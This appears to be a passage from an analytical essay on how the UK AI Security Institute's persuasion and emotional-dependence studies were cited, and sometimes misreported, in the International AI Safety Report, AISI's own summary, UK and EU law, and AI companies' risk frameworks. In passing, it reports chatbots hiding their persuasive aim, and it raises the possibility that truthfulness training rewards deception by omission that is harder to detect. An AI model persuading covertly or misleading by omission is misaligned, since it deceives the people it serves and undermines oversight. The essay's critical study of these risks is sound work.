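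The political experiments depended less on companies than AISI's tests of unreleased models do, because the researchers used the commercial chatbots much as any customer could. Lacking official figures for the size of these models, Hackenburg and colleagues used estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and for GPT-4.5 they relied on public remarks by people in the industry. If AISI had confidential figures, the researchers did not use them, so its relationship with the companies gave this study no visible advantage in data.

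It also did not stop the researchers from criticising the companies' products. They reported, for example, that GPT-4.5's claims were no more accurate than those of a small version of Llama. The main text of the 2026 article is less specific, stating that some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others "far less" so, with details in an appendix. There is no evidence that any company asked for the models to go unnamed there, but naming them would have made the comparison more useful to the public.

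## How the findings reached policy and risk assessments

When *Science* published the political experiments in December 2025, the AI Security Institute said the results should help developers and policymakers see which causes of AI persuasion deserve attention. It also urged them to monitor persuasion in new models, keep accuracy a priority and build safeguards. Policy documents have since cited the research, but a citation does not show that the results were reported correctly or that they affected any decision.

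### The International AI Safety Report

The political experiments reached an international audience through the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI risks that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts advised on the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers had full discretion over the content and made no specific policy recommendations. The report can therefore show that a finding reached governments, but not that a government acted on it.

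Nine AISI staff worked in the report's secretariat, alongside five people from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Helen Margetts, who co-wrote the 2025 political study, was a senior adviser, and her co-authors Kobi Hackenburg and Luke Hewitt were informal reviewers. These connections made it unusually easy for the study to get into the report, but it is also one of the largest experiments on the subject and would probably have been hard to leave out.

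Bengio and colleagues cite the study in six sentences, a table and a chart in their section on manipulation. They use it as evidence that conversations with AI can change opinions, that some of the change lasts, that larger models persuade more, and that training models on persuasive success makes them more persuasive. They also cite it among studies in which personalisation added little or nothing.

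But the section omits the study's main explanation, that chatbots persuade more when they make more factual claims, and its finding that several methods of increasing persuasion reduced accuracy. Bengio and colleagues write that there is limited evidence on what affects how manipulative AI content is. That judgement about manipulation is defensible, because the number of claims was never randomised separately from reply length. Still, a policymaker who read only this section would learn more about model size than about the prompt that increased persuasion most.

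The section also makes the AISI study appear to have measured manipulation rather than persuasion. Bengio and colleagues define manipulation as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding, and distinguish it from persuasion by honest, rational argument. Their table lists the AISI result among "estimates of model manipulation capabilities". The label is partly justified, because the chatbots did conceal their goal. However, the rating scale does not distinguish the effect of manipulation from that of honest argument, so the 9-point effect cannot be read as the amount of manipulation.

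### How confident the report is about manipulation

Bengio and colleagues are fairly confident that AI can change beliefs in experiments, but much less confident about its effects outside them. They found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread, or that it works better than human-made content. AI companies' investigations of influence operations found few signs that people widely shared the material. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated.

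The assessments cite one example of influence with a practical result, a study estimating that consumer complaints written with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation. Winning compensation is closer to everyday persuasion than a shift on a rating scale is, but persuading a bank with a well-written complaint is quite different from changing a voter's mind.

The review is also cautious about remedies. Labelling content as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive, and people who know a lot about AI seem to be deceived as easily as others. Training models to be truthful could help, but may reward them for deception that is harder to detect. This complicates AISI's advice to prioritise accuracy, because a chatbot trained to pass a fact-checker could learn to mislead people by leaving things out, which the fact-checker would not detect.

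Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI was at least as persuasive as non-experts and could match experts in written messages. That conclusion was out of date four months later, when the first results of the contest with expert humans showed AI beating champion debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations. An annual review can be slow to reflect new results, even when AISI runs both the contest and part of the review's secretariat.

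### What the report says about dependence and overreliance

The AISI trials had less influence on the review's section about human autonomy, which covers emotional dependence and overreliance. Bengio and colleagues do not appear to cite the political-knowledge, personal-advice or month-long relationship trials there, although they cite theoretical articles co-written by some of the same researchers. This is probably partly because all three trials first appeared in the last four months of 2025, shortly before the review.

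Without those trials, the evidence on dependence comes mainly from companies and universities. Bengio and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. That would be about a million people, based on the 700 million weekly users they cite elsewhere in the section. They call the wider evidence on AI companions early and mixed, since some studies link heavy use to loneliness and others find that chatbots reduce it.

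The month-long AISI trial would have added a much higher figure, since Kirk and colleagues reported "signals of dependency formation" in 23% of participants, about 150 times OpenAI's rate of 0.15%. Almost all of this difference could come from definitions, because the trial counted even very slight changes in people's ratings. A risk assessor who put the two figures in the same table would be comparing different things. The trial's random assignment would have been more useful, because it let the researchers show that warm chatbots increased attachment without a detectable effect on emotional health.

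Bengio and colleagues base their discussion of overreliance on studies of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output and discount evidence against it. In one experiment with 2,784 people, participants corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort. The review also describes "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff depend too much on AI. Because an employer can test staff on routine work without interfering in their health or relationships, such drills could provide the evidence about wrong advice that AISI's personal-advice trial avoided collecting.

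Press accounts made some of these conclusions sound firmer. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, AI use is "increasingly impairing people's ability to make informed decisions". Bengio and colleagues had written that AI may harm critical thinking in some contexts, and that the research was at an early stage. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* describes a group of users who "are developing" pathological dependence. The original referred to users who had developed it or were at risk of doing so, so this small change in wording presents some people at risk as already becoming dependent.

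### AISI's own summary for policymakers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) controlled the wording of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The report summarised two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) described it as a "clear, authoritative picture" free of hype and listed human influence among its subjects. AISI credits Summerfield, Kirk and Hackenburg, who had run the experiments, among the report's authors.

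The UK AI Security Institute's summary misstates the study's findings about model size. The institute writes that persuasiveness increases with scale among both open and commercial models, but the study's estimate for commercial models was too imprecise to show whether size made them more or less persuasive.

The summary also lists model size among the factors that make chatbots more persuasive and less accurate. But according to the caption of the accompanying chart, open models become more accurate as they grow. The broader warning should therefore leave out model size, though it has some support because prompts that demanded many facts did reduce accuracy.

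The British technology trade body techUK repeated these simplified statements in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. It listed the headings on scale and accuracy but left out the differences between open and commercial models. A company that read only the list might conclude that it should worry mainly about its largest model, but the experiments suggest that it should also test every substantial update.

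The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described its political-knowledge trials more carefully, but made them sound more realistic than they were. Under a heading about "real-world settings", it writes that AI may not increase belief in misinformation more than internet search does. The evidence came from a randomised experiment in which paid participants researched assigned subjects, which is not how most people come across political claims. AISI adds that the question remains open and that other studies have reached different results.

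The summary also repeats the mistaken claim that the researchers' election survey covered only the last week before the vote.

The summary's section on emotional dependence says that the UK AI Security Institute ran large randomised trials, but leaves out their results. The only evidence it gives is the survey in which a third of adults reported emotional use, and the Reddit posts during service failures. Readers of the summary therefore saw people describing withdrawal symptoms, but not the more mixed trial results, which came out as a preprint in the same month.

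### How the number of participants changed

The sample size of the political study is a simple example of how an error moves from research into policy.

| Date | Document | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Preprint | 76,977 participants |
| 4 December 2025 | AISI's announcement | "over 76,000 participants" |
| February 2026 | International AI Safety Report | 76,977, in a column headed "Number of participants" |
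| 4 February 2026 | Correction in *Science* | 76,977 responses from 42,357 people |

The international review copied the number correctly from the preprint, which it cited instead of the *Science* article. A correction appeared in the same month as the review, almost certainly too late to be included. Governments therefore received a figure 82% higher than the actual number of participants.

This error probably did little harm, since it is unlikely to change anyone's decision about chatbot policy. With the correct number, the AISI study would still be the largest in the table, but its sample would be 1.6 times as large as that of the next largest experiment, which has 25,982 participants, instead of three times.

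The same table gives the study's effect as 12 percentage points. The average across all conditions was 9.4 points, and the closest published figure is 11.8, for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. Bengio and colleagues may have chosen the strongest model deliberately, because a risk assessment should consider what a capable model can do. But they don't explain the choice in the table, and a reader who took 12 points as the average would overestimate it by more than a quarter.

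Bengio and colleagues' figure for model size could mislead policymakers more. They write that each tenfold increase in training computation adds around 1.8 points, which matches the result for open models that received identical conversational training. The researchers' preregistered estimate, which covered all models together, was 1.59. Someone predicting the effect of a hundredfold increase in computation would get 3.7 points from the open models, 3.2 from all models and 0.6 from the commercial models alone.

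The caption under the chart of model size introduces another mistake by describing people who talked with larger models as "more likely to change their beliefs". The chart shows average movement on a scale, not how many people changed their minds.

### British law

British ministers and officials can easily hear about AISI's results. AISI's parent department is also responsible for the Online Safety Act 2023, and the department's minister for both AI and online safety, Kanishka Narayan, wrote a foreword to the international review. These connections do not show that officials used the findings.

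In 2026, the government moved to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act. The Act deals mainly with illegal content and material harmful to children. A chatbot that persuades an adult to support high-speed rail produces neither, even if several of its statistics are wrong. Most of the persuasion that AISI measured would therefore remain lawful even if the Act covered more chatbots.

There are exceptions. The Act covers the offence of foreign interference, so it could apply if a foreign state secretly used chatbots to influence an election. It also covers encouragement of suicide and serious self-harm, which a chatbot might produce when talking to a vulnerable user. But these rules concern what the chatbot writes or who is behind it, not the gradual attachment that Kirk and colleagues measured, which can grow during harmless conversations.

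The Elections Act 2022 requires much digital campaign material in the UK to carry an imprint that names the person or organisation behind it. An imprint on a campaign's chatbot would help voters see who was trying to influence them and help a regulator trace the campaign. But it would probably not make the chatbot much less persuasive, since chatbots in the university election studies persuaded even participants who had been warned beforehand.

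### European law

The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The EU adopted the Act in 2024, before AISI's first political experiment began, so the experiment could not have influenced the text. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025.

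The study could help people interpret the ban only to a limited extent. A persuasive effect shows that a conversation changed people's answers, but not that it made them less able to make an informed decision. The political-knowledge trials suggest that people can be persuaded while learning true facts. A chatbot allowed to invent evidence comes closer to what the ban covers because it may use deception. A regulator would still have to show significant harm, which is difficult when the study measured a change of opinion about railways.

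The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses risk before anyone has shown harm in a particular case. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Under the code, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess, alongside cyber-attacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

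The EU published the Code on 10 July 2025 and the AISI preprint appeared later that month, so the published study also came too late to inform the Code. The dates alone don't rule out that AISI researchers discussed early results with the drafters.

The study does reveal a possible weakness in how the EU decides which models to cover. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common approximation for the computation used in training is

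computation = 6 × parameters × units of training text

The small Llama model in the AISI study has 8 billion parameters, and its developer, Meta, trained it on about 15 trillion units (words or fragments of words). Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 7 × 10²³ operations, roughly a fourteenth of the threshold. Yet when a reward model chose its replies, the small Llama was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

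This does not quite show that a dangerously persuasive system could escape the rules, because the reward model was a version of GPT-4o and probably used more computation than the threshold. The European Commission can also classify smaller models as posing a systemic risk. But a regulator that looked only at the size of the model writing the messages would miss the reward model, which made them persuasive.

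### AI companies' decisions

OpenAI's first framework for severe risks, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside threats such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons. In April 2025, the company removed persuasion from the list and chose to handle it through its rules on political use and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind did the opposite that September, adding harmful manipulation to its own framework to cover models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

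The AISI study could not have prompted OpenAI's decision, since its third experiment was still running in April. Google DeepMind made its change two months after the preprint, so it could have taken the results into account, but it could also have been responding to other research, its own tests or the new European Code.

The findings do not clearly favour either decision. Under its revised framework, OpenAI tracked a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. AISI showed that persuasion is measurable, but the effects it found in surveys do not establish severe harm. Most of AI's effect on opinions in the 2026 contest also faded within months. But an election result stands even if voters' opinions later drift back, so a temporary effect at the right moment could have permanent consequences.

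Google DeepMind's category is hard to measure for a different reason. People in the AISI experiments rated policies, signed petitions and gave away small bonuses. None of these tests shows whether a chatbot could talk an official into a dangerous decision or persuade someone to hand over their savings. A company could study such cases with AISI's random assignment and control groups, but it would need new tasks, and it is hard to design harmless tasks that resemble high-stakes decisions.

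The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can pass its methods directly to companies through its agreements with them. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes research on societal resilience, and it has also expanded its research agreement with Google DeepMind. These agreements make cooperation easier, but they are not evidence that a company has changed a model or delayed a release because of the persuasion results.

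A developer could use the findings to test its chatbot fairly cheaply before each major update. If scores varied as much as in the 2025 study, it would need about 310 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3.5-point difference between the old and new versions. At £3 per person, the participants would cost about £1,900. The test would have a good chance of catching a change as large as the one between the two versions of GPT-4o, which AISI measured only after OpenAI had released both.
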